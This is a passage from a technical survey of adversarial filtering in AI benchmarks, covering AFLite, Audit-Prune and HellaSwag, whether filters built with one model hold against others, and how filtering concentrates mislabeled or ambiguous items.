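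Schwartz and Stanovsky object that understanding language depends on such defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader should assume so unless told otherwise. Balanced data would stop a model from learning this default.

The two positions conflict less if one separates testing from training. A test can reasonably leave out items that a model could answer from a default, to find out whether it can also handle the exceptions. But a model that never trains on ordinary cases may have no way to learn the defaults.

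The strict definition has the advantage that anyone can check it. Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items that contain a word, p̂ is the share of those items with a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third for SNLI. If 40 percent of the 900 items with some word are entailments, z is about 4.2, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. With only 9 items, z would be 0.4. The test flags many common words in SNLI that occur with one label only slightly more often than expected, including "for" and "to", which occur more often in neutral items.

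The same researchers tested a different filter, dataset cartography, which keeps the items on which a model's confidence changes most during training. The SNLI items it kept had far fewer flagged words than a random sample of the same size. A filter based on a model's behavior can therefore weaken many word clues at once without a list of them. Gardner and colleagues still find it "somewhat unsatisfying" to delete whole items because of one feature. They note that filtering could effectively remove an extreme case, such as the word "nobody", from the dataset.

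### Filters aimed at named clues

A researcher who knows which clues to remove can target them directly. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) turns the z statistic into a filter. The method builds a new dataset in batches, finds the features that most strongly predict each label so far, and rejects new items that pair those features with the label they predict. The features include words, pairs of words, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT.

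This filter rejected about 85 percent of the new items that a language model trained on SNLI wrote. Wu and colleagues then trained the generator to avoid the flagged features and combined its filtered output with filtered SNLI. With the combined data, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.3 to 82.8 percent on the "hard" part of SNLI's test set but fell from 90.5 to 88.1 percent on the ordinary test set. The new items may account for some of these changes, so the result doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

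AFLite does less well when researchers check it against clues they chose in advance. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used it on 86,000 tweets labelled for toxic language, keeping a third of the training set. The correlation between swear words and the toxic label was 0.672 in the full data, 0.668 in a random third and 0.602 after AFLite.

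The effect on models was smaller still. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 65 percent of the harmless tweets with swear words after training on all the data, and 68 percent after training on AFLite's selection. AFLite also reduced the correlation between toxicity labels and African American English from 0.408 to 0.358, but the model's false alarm rate on tweets in that dialect stayed at 16.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues point out that these clues come from how people use and judge language in society, whereas SNLI's come from crowd workers' formulas. Swear words do often occur in toxic tweets, so their correlation with toxicity labels shouldn't fall to zero.

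Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, found that AFLite was similarly unhelpful for questions about the order of events. People usually see a doctor after getting sick, so a model may give that order even when a text describes the reverse. On items where such expectations mislead, AFLite changed RoBERTa's average score from 73.6 to 72.3 on one dataset and from 31.8 to 32.7 on another. Adding machine-written counterexamples to the training data gave slightly better scores of 74.2 and 32.9.

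### AFLite against a targeted filter

Namjoo and colleagues compared AFLite with their own targeted filter, Audit-Prune, on TruthfulQA. Each of the benchmark's 790 pairs has a true and a false answer to the same question. The cues to remove were six surface features that had given away many of the true answers: the number of negations, whether the answer starts with one, the share of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how often words repeat.

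They use AUC, the area under the curve, to measure how well a classifier can tell true answers from false ones using these cues. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. On the full benchmark, a classifier using the six cues reaches 0.715.

Audit-Prune works as follows:

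1. Train a logistic regression on the six cues to tell true answers from false ones.
2. Give each pair a score for how much it strengthens the overall pattern.
3. Delete the pair with the highest score and repeat from step 1, until the AUC on held-out pairs is 0.53 or lower.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that don't push the AUC above 0.53.

The score for pair i is

b(i) = Σ |β_f| × |Δz_f(i)|

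where β_f is the classifier's weight for cue f, and Δz_f(i) is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on that cue, in standard deviations. The sum includes only the cues on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset's average. True answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations, so a pair with the negation in its true answer gets a higher score for it. A pair with the negation in its false answer gets nothing, because it weakens the pattern.

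This procedure kept 476 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and then restored. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already adapted AFLite to evaluation sets. For their AFLite run, Namjoo and colleagues embedded the answers with a general-purpose model and deleted ten pairs per round. The table gives the AUC of the six cues on the remaining pairs.

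| Pairs kept | Random deletion | AFLite | Audit-Prune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 | 0.713 | 0.640 | 0.580 |
| 536 | 0.716 | 0.610 | 0.556 |
| 476 | 0.715 | 0.603 | 0.528 |
| 408 | 0.710 | 0.586 | 0.519 |

At 476 pairs, AFLite had removed about half of the cues' advantage over guessing, and Audit-Prune had removed almost nine tenths. Half is substantial for an algorithm that wasn't given the cues. But after AFLite deleted 314 pairs, there was still a pattern detectable with six simple measurements. Many of the deleted pairs were evidently predictable for other reasons, which may include artifacts outside the six cues.

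The comparison favors Audit-Prune because it measures success by the same six cues that Audit-Prune removes, and Audit-Prune stops only when that measure is low enough. The researchers chose the cues by hand with TruthfulQA in mind. All six come from the answers alone, so the AUC can't reveal clues that depend on the question. The researchers warn that a low AUC doesn't guarantee that the benchmark is free of artifacts.

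In a further experiment, the researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the cues pointed to the false answer. They trained truth classifiers on embeddings from nine models, using either all of TruthfulQA or the cleaned version, and tested them on the new pairs. With embeddings from Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier chose the true answer 27 percent of the time after training on the full dataset and 45 percent after training on the cleaned one. Five of the nine classifiers improved by more than chance would explain. On 131 pairs with naturally written answers, none of the nine changed significantly. Training on the cleaned data therefore made several classifiers less dependent on the six cues, but not noticeably better at recognizing true statements. The experiment didn't include AFLite's selection, so it can't show whether AFLite would have done as well.

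Even a targeted filter deletes some questions for the wrong reason. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of TruthfulQA's true answers and in none of its false ones. The word therefore gives away the true answer, but it is also the natural answer to many questions about what happens if someone ignores a superstition. Audit-Prune kept only 6 of the 22 pairs about superstitions, compared with 78 of the 100 in the general misconceptions category.

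## Does a filter made with one model hold against another?

Suppose a filter model answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 300 that it fails. A newer model fails 150 of the original 1,000. If all 150 are among the kept items, the newer model scores 50 percent on the filtered set. If its failures are independent of the filter model's, it will fail about 15 percent of the kept items and score about 85 percent. It also scores 85 percent on the full set, so in this case filtering has not made the test harder for it.

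In general,

accuracy on the filtered set = 1 − s × e / k

where k is the number of items kept, e is the number of items the newer model fails in the original set, and s is the share of those failures that are among the kept items. The table applies this to three models, again with 300 items kept out of 1,000.

| Items the model fails | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Filtered set, if all failures are among the 300 | Filtered set, if failures are independent |
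|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 150 | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| 30 | 97% | 90% | 97% |

The filter model itself scores zero, because the filtered set consists of its own failures. A different model with the same overall accuracy could score 70 percent, so filtering can make two equally accurate models look very different. A model with only 30 failures can't score below 90 percent, even if the filter model also failed on all 30. How much filtering lowers a newer model's score therefore depends on how many errors the two models share, and the effect fades as the newer model makes fewer errors.

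Real filters are less exact than this. AFLite deletes items whose labels linear classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings, which aren't quite the same items the model gets right. AF changes items instead of deleting them. But the number of errors and their overlap still matter.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Models could fail the same items because some items are hard for everyone, or because the models share more specific weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such weaknesses by comparing the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly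 ten-option questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Agreement was higher when two models had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. It was also higher when both were accurate, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities.

These figures don't give the value of s, because they cover only questions that both models failed. But if models made mistakes independently, they wouldn't choose the same wrong option so often. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

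*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This partly offsets a filter's loss of effectiveness, because a newer model makes fewer errors but may share more of them with other strong models. The similarity may not help an old filter, though, since the model used to make it may be much weaker than the ones researchers want to test.

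### BERT-Base as the filter for HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues wanted to know how HellaSwag would hold up against future models. Since they couldn't test those, they weakened the filter instead. They made several versions of the WikiHow questions, each with a different filter model, and tested BERT-Large on all of them. No workers checked these versions.

SWAG's filter barely lowered BERT-Large's accuracy. When the filter model was BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters, BERT-Large scored 63 percent. When BERT-Large was also the filter model, it scored about 41 percent. The BERT-Base filter was therefore partly effective against BERT-Large, but much less so than BERT-Large's own filter.

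The HellaSwag paper concluded that a more powerful model would do better on the dataset but still not solve it. RoBERTa, about the same size as BERT-Large, then scored 90.9 percent on the WikiHow questions.

The experiment probably overstated how well a filter holds against another model, because the two models it compared were so similar. BERT-Base and BERT-Large learned from the same text by the same method, so similar machine-written endings are likely to fool both. RoBERTa learned from far more text. We can't tell from its score alone whether its errors overlapped less with BERT-Large's or were just fewer, but either would weaken the filter.

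HellaSwag was also hard for models unlike BERT, such as ESIM+ELMo. GPT and BERT-Base, which are the same size, scored 41.7 and 40.5 percent overall. BERT-Base scored lower than GPT on WikiHow (37.7 against 40.5 percent) but higher on ActivityNet (45.7 against 43.8). If the filter had heavily penalized models related to BERT, BERT-Base should have scored lower on both. This comparison is slightly uncertain because another copy of GPT generated the wrong endings, which could have raised or lowered GPT's own score.

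### SNLI filtered with three sets of embeddings

With AFLite, changing the filter model means changing the source of the embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI separately with embeddings from three models: ESIM with GloVe, BERT and RoBERTa. They then trained and tested three models on each version. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

| Model tested | All of SNLI | Filtered with ESIM+GloVe | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
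|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| Training items left | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

Even the weakest filter lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 13.7 points. A rough check against the formula assumes that the development set shrank in the same proportion as the training set. In that case, the ESIM+GloVe filter kept a quarter of the development items, and these contained about 70 percent of RoBERTa's errors, nearly three times as many as they would if the errors were independent. The 70 percent figure is too high if RoBERTa also got worse because it trained on the filtered data.

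Filtering with stronger embeddings lowered all three models' scores without changing their order, and the model that supplied the new embeddings lost the most each time. When BERT's embeddings replaced ESIM+GloVe's, BERT's score fell by 12.9 points, and RoBERTa's and ESIM+ELMo's fell by between 7 and 8 points each. When RoBERTa's embeddings replaced BERT's, RoBERTa's score fell by 8.8 points, BERT's by 4.8 and ESIM+ELMo's by 2.3.

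Three models are too few to establish a pattern. Each stronger filter also deleted more items, so the tests differ in more than which model filtered them.

### Eighteen filter models

The largest study of this question is *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, in which Phang and colleagues used 18 models both as filters and as test subjects. The weakest was a MiniBERTa, a BERT-like model trained on about a million words, and the largest was a DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters. Versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLM-R, ELECTRA and BART came in between. These were the usual models for language benchmarks at the time, and all needed fine-tuning.

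The researchers filtered the validation sets of four benchmarks. SNLI and MultiNLI are inference datasets. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, the first about written passages and the second about social situations.

They had to adapt AFLite, because they wanted to filter only the test items and leave the training data for the tested models alone:

1. Fine-tune the filter model on a small part of the training data, which was 10 percent for the inference datasets and 5,000 items for the other two.
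2. Use it to compute embeddings for both the training items and the validation items.
3. Run AFLite on the training items as usual, with 64 linear classifiers in each round.
4. In the same round, have those classifiers predict the validation items too, and delete every validation item with a predictability score of 0.75 or more.

AFLite never trains a classifier on the validation items, and its limit on deletions per round doesn't apply to them. In most cases, it removed more than half of the validation set in the first round.

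Phang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of all 18 models on the full, unfiltered training data and tested each copy on every filtered set. A tested model's answer to a given item is therefore the same before and after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues had retrained their models on filtered data, which makes it harder to tell whether a lower score comes from harder test items or worse training. Phang and colleagues repeated the filtering and fine-tuning three times and averaged the results.

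The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, in percent, before any filtering.

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | SocialIQA | Cosmos QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest MiniBERTa | 73.4 | 60.2 | 42.4 | 41.6 |
| BERT-Large | 91.0 | 85.5 | 65.5 | 61.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.8 | 89.6 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 92.7 | 90.3 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 93.1 | 90.8 | 81.2 | 87.6 |

Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered the scores of all the tested models on all four benchmarks. The effect was greatest on the inference datasets. After filtering with DeBERTa v3 Large, the strongest of the 18 models, no model scored above 45 percent on MultiNLI, where guessing gets about a third right.

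DeBERTa v3 Large failed only 9 percent of the full MultiNLI validation set, but it and every other model failed at least 55 percent of the items that remained after filtering. This implies that models with different designs and training methods made many of the same errors. People also tended to disagree about the labels of these items, so not all of the overlap reflects a shared lack of skill.

Apart from the weakest model, the strength of the filter model had no consistent effect on how many items were left in MultiNLI and SNLI. Stronger filters were therefore keeping harder items in these datasets, rather than just deleting more.

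Scores held up better on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance even after the strongest filtering. The researchers suggest that these tasks were harder for the models to begin with, so the linear classifiers had more trouble picking out the easy items.

The weakest models, the MiniBERTas and BERT-Base, were an exception to the general trend. On every benchmark except Cosmos QA, they scored slightly higher on items chosen by strong filters than on items chosen by weak ones. Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. Some items may be easier for weak models than for strong ones, so a weak filter deletes them and a strong filter keeps them. Or weak filters may keep items on which simple rules of thumb fail, such as assuming that a hypothesis is true because it repeats the premise's words. Weak models that rely on those rules would score below chance on such items,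 while a strong filter model would answer them correctly and delete them. Under both explanations, weak models share more errors with weak filters than with strong ones.

### Why did the rankings change?

Each filter model produced a different ranking of the 18 models, even when the researchers excluded each model's results on data it had been used to filter. Strong filters distorted the rankings most on MultiNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

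Phang and colleagues interpret this result in two ways. Filtering may bias the selection of items, making comparisons on the filtered set unreliable, or the rankings may be unstable because the remaining items are so hard that every model is close to guessing. On the filtered inference datasets, all models scored between about 35 and 45 percent, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

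Noise could do this. If 1,000 items remain, a score of 40 percent has a random error of about 1.5 points, while eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be only about 0.6 points apart.

Some of the rankings also depended on small score differences before filtering. The five best models on SNLI scored between 92.6 and 93.1 percent, so their original order meant little, and a changed ranking isn't always a worse one. On Cosmos QA, RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa v3 Large were 9 points apart. A gap that large is harder to reverse, which fits the finding that rankings were steadier on Cosmos QA.

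For someone choosing between models, the two readings have much the same consequence, because a noisy ranking is no more useful than a biased one. But the remedies differ, because more test items would reduce the noise without removing a bias toward one model's failures.

### The penalty on the filter model

Phang and colleagues looked for that bias by comparing each model's rank on the full validation set with its rank on the set filtered with that model. No model rose, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom.

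Noise can't easily explain this. It would tend to push the top models down, since they have little room to rise, but it should also push some of the lower ones up. The filtered dataset is evidently harder for the model used to filter it than for the others.

The filter and the tested copy start from the same pre-trained network, but the researchers fine-tuned them separately, on different amounts of data. They still shared enough errors to produce the penalty. Training a new filter in each round, as AF does, may therefore avoid selecting examples that exploit the quirks of one training run, but it can't avoid selecting those that exploit weaknesses from pre-training.

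The penalty is usually too small to hide a large difference in ability. BERT-Large had the highest initial score on HellaSwag despite being the filter model, and RoBERTa beat BERT on WinoGrande even though RoBERTa's embeddings had decided which questions to delete. On ImageNet, there was no visible penalty at all. Le Bras and colleagues tested eight image classifiers after filtering with EfficientNet-B7's features, and EfficientNet-B7 lost the fewest points of the eight:

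| Classifier | All of ImageNet | Random 40% | Filtered 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 (the filter model) | 84.4 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7 | 78.6 | 62.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3 | 69.6 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.4 | 65.9 | 46.9 |

ResNets are an older type of image classifier with a different design, so the filter clearly worked across families. It is less clear why the model used for filtering showed no penalty. Unlike the 18 language models, all of these classifiers trained on the filtered images before the test. The strongest classifier may have been the best at learning from unusual examples, which could have hidden a penalty.

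Phang and colleagues recommend against using the filter model to measure how hard a filtered dataset is. BERT's first score on HellaSwag and RoBERTa's scores on WinoGrande and filtered SNLI are among the best-known results, and they all come from the model that did the filtering. Some of the difficulty they suggest may therefore be specific to that model.

### Questions written to fool a model

The same problem can arise when people, rather than an algorithm, choose the items. For some datasets, crowd workers try to write items that a model gets wrong, and they see the model's answer to each item as they write it. Phang and colleagues ran a smaller study on two of these datasets, Adversarial NLI (ANLI) and AdversarialQA.

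Workers wrote ANLI in three rounds, trying to fool BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. Before each new round, the model was trained on items from the previous rounds. AdversarialQA, in which a model answers a question about a paragraph, has three parts. Workers wrote one to fool BiDAF, a network that predates BERT, one to fool BERT-Large and one to fool RoBERTa-Large.

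The researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary data (SNLI and MultiNLI for ANLI, and the standard reading test SQuAD for AdversarialQA), then tested them on the adversarial items. About half the models scored at chance on ANLI's first round, and the stronger ones scored well above it. On the second and third rounds, nearly all scored at chance except the largest DeBERTas.

RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the two rounds written against it. A model that has only lost its usual clues should guess and get about a third right. The lower score means the workers had found items on which RoBERTa reliably picks a wrong answer. Again, Phang and colleagues tested a different copy of the model from the one the workers had faced.

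AdversarialQA gave broadly similar results. Its questions were harder for all the models, and generally harder when the workers had written them against a stronger model, but scores stayed well above chance.

These results are consistent with those for AFLite but are weaker evidence. Only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were used both as targets and as tested models, and neither was as strong as the filters that had distorted the rankings most. Collecting more such datasets is expensive because people have to write every item.

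These datasets also become less adversarial over time. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) rescored several adversarial datasets using newer models released over five years. The rate of decline varied between datasets and was slowest for ADVQA. The paper predicts that all such datasets will eventually become obsolete, either because models train on them or because models lose the weaknesses that the items exploit.

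### Filtering with several models

Using more than one filter model can reduce the penalty. Phang and colleagues suggest either combining a varied set of models within AFLite or filtering with each model separately and weighting items based on the results.

Suppose two models each fail 300 of 1,000 items, with 200 failures in common. If a researcher keeps the 400 items that at least one model fails, each model scores 25 percent. Keeping only the items that one of them fails would give that model zero and the other 33 percent. A third model with different weaknesses still has an advantage over both, although filtering with a more varied group of models should make that less likely.

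Keeping only the 200 shared failures would make the test harder and put more weight on items that many models find difficult. But it would leave fewer items, probably with a higher proportion of unclear or incorrect labels. The researchers warn that combining models would not solve the problem of disputed labels, because all of their filters selected such items. Combining models would also take much more computation, since the procedure has to run with every model.

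### Newer models, similar filters

The models in these experiments date from about 2018 to 2021. Two later papers report tests of similar filters with newer models.

Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open language models, from DistilGPT2 to Qwen2.5 14B, on TruthfulQA before and after filtering it with AFLite. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 476 of the 790 pairs left, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.951 after AFLite and 0.945 after random deletion. At the three other sizes they tried, the two correlations differed by no more than 0.025.

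AFLite therefore disturbed the ranking no more than simply using a smaller test would have. This is much better than the result for MultiNLI, but the conditions were easier. The embeddings came from a general-purpose model that had not been trained on TruthfulQA and wasn't one of the 14 being ranked, so no model faced a test made from its own failures. The 14 models also varied widely in ability, which makes their order harder to change. And a filter can preserve a ranking without making a benchmark much harder, so the correlations don't show how much harder AFLite made TruthfulQA.

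In the second paper, Brown and colleagues examine whether different filter models choose the same items. They used VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about the distances, sizes and positions of objects in videos. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on some of the questions without the videos, then measured how much this improved its answers to the rest. A large improvement on a question suggests that it follows a pattern a model can learn without the video, which makes the question a candidate for deletion.

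Repeating this with Llama 3 8B gave a correlation of 0.58 between the two models' rankings of the questions. The models shared 59.7 percent of their top 1,000 candidates for deletion, compared with about 21 percent expected by chance. That overlap is substantial, but a filter based on one model would still keep about 400 of the 1,000 questions that the other would delete first.

Part of this disagreement comes from the training rather than the model. Two runs of Qwen2-7B with different training settings shared only 70.9 percent of their top 1,000 questions. The difference was far larger with a simpler filter, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) that Brown and colleagues trained on hand-made features such as the average size of each type of object. Of the first 200 questions that the language model would delete, only 68 were among the random forest's first 1,000, compared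 with about 39 expected by chance. The two methods scored questions differently, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers conclude that there is "no single correct pruned set".

This experiment compares lists of items, not scores, so it doesn't directly show whether a benchmark filtered with Qwen would be hard for Llama. Two filters could choose different questions and still weaken the same pattern.

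The same researchers avoided depending on one model by writing rules for each type of question. One rule deletes questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their type. The rules removed 54 percent of VSI-Bench. When tested without the videos, all seven models scored lower on the filtered benchmark than on the original, by between 4 and 15 points. With the videos, six of the seven stayed in the same order, while InternVL3-9B rose from fifth place to third. Since the rules come from patterns in the answers rather than from the questions one model got right, no model is penalized for having been used as the filter. But someone has to find the patterns first, and the two models that had originally scored highest without the videos also had the largest drops without them.

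Results for filters made from chat models are mixed but fit the same rule. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), filtering with six models also lowered the score of a seventh and did not change the ranking. Ovcharov (2026) found in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* that filtering a legal exam with Claude Haiku 4.5 offered little protection against the stronger GPT-5.6.

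## What kind of items are left when the easy ones are gone?

A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because its official answer is wrong, and a filter treats both failures the same way. When the filter model gives a sensible answer to a mislabeled item, the filter counts a failure and keeps the item. A stronger filter model gets more of the correctly labeled items right, so the filter removes more of them, but the model still fails the mislabeled ones.

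Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are mislabeled and the filter model gets all 10 wrong, so the filter keeps them. The mislabeled items make up 1 percent of the full set. Their share rises to about 3 percent if the filter keeps 300 items, and to a third if it keeps only 30.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general rule:

share of wrong labels among survivors = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the full set, f is the share of all items that survive, and c is the share of mislabeled items that survive. The example assumes that c is 1.

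In practice c is lower, because a model sometimes gives the wrong official answer too. AFLite deleted the SNLI item about a dog, a cat and a treat, whose label was wrong but predictable from the word "cat". Le Bras and colleagues also flipped some labels in one dataset in their concentric circles experiment, and AFLite removed most of the flipped points. A linear classifier can't use the circles, so the planted numbers presumably predicted the flipped labels. AFLite can therefore remove labeling errors that follow a pattern, but it tends to keep accidental ones.

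### Wrong labels in ImageNet

ImageNet is a good place to measure the effect because people have relabeled all 50,000 of its validation images twice since its release. Guo ran public image classifiers on these images, kept those the classifiers got wrong, and used the newer relabeling to count the wrong labels among them.

| Classifiers that must fail | Images left | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 11.1% |
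| One ResNet-50 | about 12,500 | 28% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61% |

By the formula, about a fifth of the mislabeled images survived the strictest filter, compared with less than 2 percent of the correctly labeled ones. Another 26 percent of the survivors were correctly labeled but showed objects from several ImageNet categories, so a classifier might reasonably have named a different one. Only 11 percent were the kind a benchmark builder would hope to find, correctly labeled images of a single object for which none of the 66 classifiers named anything in the picture.

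Wrong labels are much more common among the images left after filtering under both relabelings, but the exact figures depend on which one is used. The two disagree on 14 percent of the images. Under the older one, 15.7 percent of all labels are wrong, compared with 69 percent for the images left after filtering.

Researchers often look for labeling errors among items whose label disagrees with a model's prediction. Guo tried this by ranking the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the official label, then taking as many of the lowest-ranked images as had survived the filter. Of these, 58 percent were mislabeled, and 77 percent had also survived the filter. A strict filter therefore keeps mostly the same items that an error detector would flag.

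AFLite uses linear classifiers instead of a model's own answers, so these numbers don't transfer directly to it. But the pattern also appears outside photographs of single objects. In VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of them had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19 percent of all the questions tested, 44 percent of those that a given model failed (the median across models), and 66 percent of those that all six models failed.

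### Do people agree about the items that survive?

In SNLI and MultiNLI, five crowd workers labeled each validation item, and the official label is the one that at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues, who filtered these datasets with 18 models, used the existing labels to check how often the workers had agreed.

Agreement was high among the items that AFLite deleted in its first round, whichever model supplied the embeddings. It was lower among the items that survived to the end, and fell almost steadily as the filter model got stronger.

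Le Bras and colleagues report human accuracy on SNLI, alongside that of the models they trained:

| Version of SNLI | People | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 88.1% | 92.6% |
| Filtered with ESIM+GloVe | 82.3% | 78.9% |
| Filtered with BERT | 80.3% | 71.4% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 77.8% | 62.6% |

The human figures come from the same five labels per item, not from a new test, so they support Phang and colleagues' finding but are not independent evidence for it. The figures probably give the share of individual labels that match the official one. If so, an average of about 4.4 of the five workers agreed with the official label before filtering and 3.9 afterwards. On that reading, the lowest possible value would be 60 percent, because an item needs three matching labels to have an official label, so a fall of 10 points is considerable.

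RoBERTa's score fell three times as much as people's, from 4 points above theirs to 15 below. Disputed labels therefore don't seem to explain most of its drop, although the gap in the last row is exaggerated because the filter used RoBERTa's own embeddings to choose which items to keep.

Phang and colleagues list three possible reasons for low agreement on an item: it may be difficult enough for careless people to get wrong, it may be ambiguous, or it may be mislabeled. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a label is wrong. They cite earlier research that found people can have real and lasting disagreements about inference items. For example, readers may differ on how likely something has to be before it "follows" from a premise.

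Ambiguous items can still be informative if a benchmark scores models against the spread of human answers. Suppose three of five people label an item neutral and two label it a contradiction. One model gives these labels probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and another gives them 99 and 1 percent. Both choose "neutral", so both get full marks for accuracy. If the score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each person's label, the first model's penalty is 0.67 and the second's is 1.85, because the second gave only 1 percent to a label that two of the five people chose.

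Phang and colleagues suggest building a benchmark by finding low-agreement items and collecting more labels for them, since five labels per item are too few to estimate how annotators' answers are spread. This would make good use of ambiguous items but would not help with plain mistakes. Most filtered benchmarks still report accuracy against a single answer.

### What is wrong with HellaSwag's questions?

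AF doesn't delete questions, so it can't increase the proportion of bad ones as AFLite does. But it can make a question bad by selecting a machine-written ending that is also a right answer.

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, checked all 10,042 validation questions for this and other faults. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check each question for bad grammar and nonsense in one round. In another, they used it to judge whether the official ending was the best, whether any others were equally good, and whether all four were implausible. The percentages below are the shares of questions with each fault.

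| Fault | All | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
| Ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5 | 71.1 | 90.9 |
| Another ending equally good | 21.1 | 31.3 | 16.3 |
| All endings implausible | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Official ending not the best | 3.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

In the first round, Claude found only 4.9 percent of the questions free of problems. An earlier blog post by Edwin Chen estimated from 300 questions that 36 percent contained errors. Much of the difference probably comes from different definitions of an error.

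Most of these faults have little to do with filtering. People wrote the contexts, which are video captions and how-to articles, and AF never changes them. GPT wrote only the wrong endings, as Chizhov and colleagues themselves describe, although they also blame it for the ungrammatical ActivityNet contexts. The bad grammar and nonsense in the wrong endings do come from GPT, and HellaSwag's creators wanted the nonsense.

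The faults that filtering could have caused are rival endings at least as good as the official one. GPT would have written some acceptable endings even without AF, and nobody has audited the same questions with unfiltered endings, so it is unclear how many of these rivals AF caused.

The 31.3 percent figure for ActivityNet is also probably too high. If that many questions had another ending as good as the official one, people would choose it about half the time on those questions, and their overall accuracy could hardly exceed 85 percent. But the workers' majority vote was right on 94 percent of the ActivityNet questions in the test set. Claude knew which ending was official and the workers didn't, so many of the endings it called "equally good" were probably acceptable but slightly worse.

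The same researchers used the audit and their tests of models without the context to make GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag. They removed the most questions for ungrammatical or nonsensical contexts (4,064) and ungrammatical wrong endings (1,975). They removed another 583 for rival endings and 510 for large differences in length. Finally, they removed 1,076 questions that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the context. That left 1,525 questions, or 15 percent.

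This last step is a form of adversarial filtering. Without the context, the smaller models score below chance on GoldenSwag, partly because the questions they got right had been removed. With the context, the smaller models do worse than on HellaSwag and the larger ones do better. The larger models' gain suggests that faulty questions had lowered their HellaSwag scores.

GoldenSwag leaves out questions with ungrammatical wrong endings but not those with nonsensical ones, so a model may still be able to reject many endings as absurd. Also, 98 percent of the remaining questions come from WikiHow, the part of HellaSwag whose correct endings are most likely to be in a model's training data.

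### Finding wrong labels with item response theory

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, is one way to separate hard items from mislabeled ones. It uses a table of which test-takers got which items right to estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. The strongest test-takers are the most likely to get a hard item right if its answer key is correct, and the least likely if the item is mislabeled.

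Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this to 114 language models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which response to a user is better, and three ask factual or mathematical questions. The probability that a model matches the official answer is

P = g + (u − g) × σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases. The value g is the probability for very weak models, who mostly guess, and u is the probability for arbitrarily strong ones.

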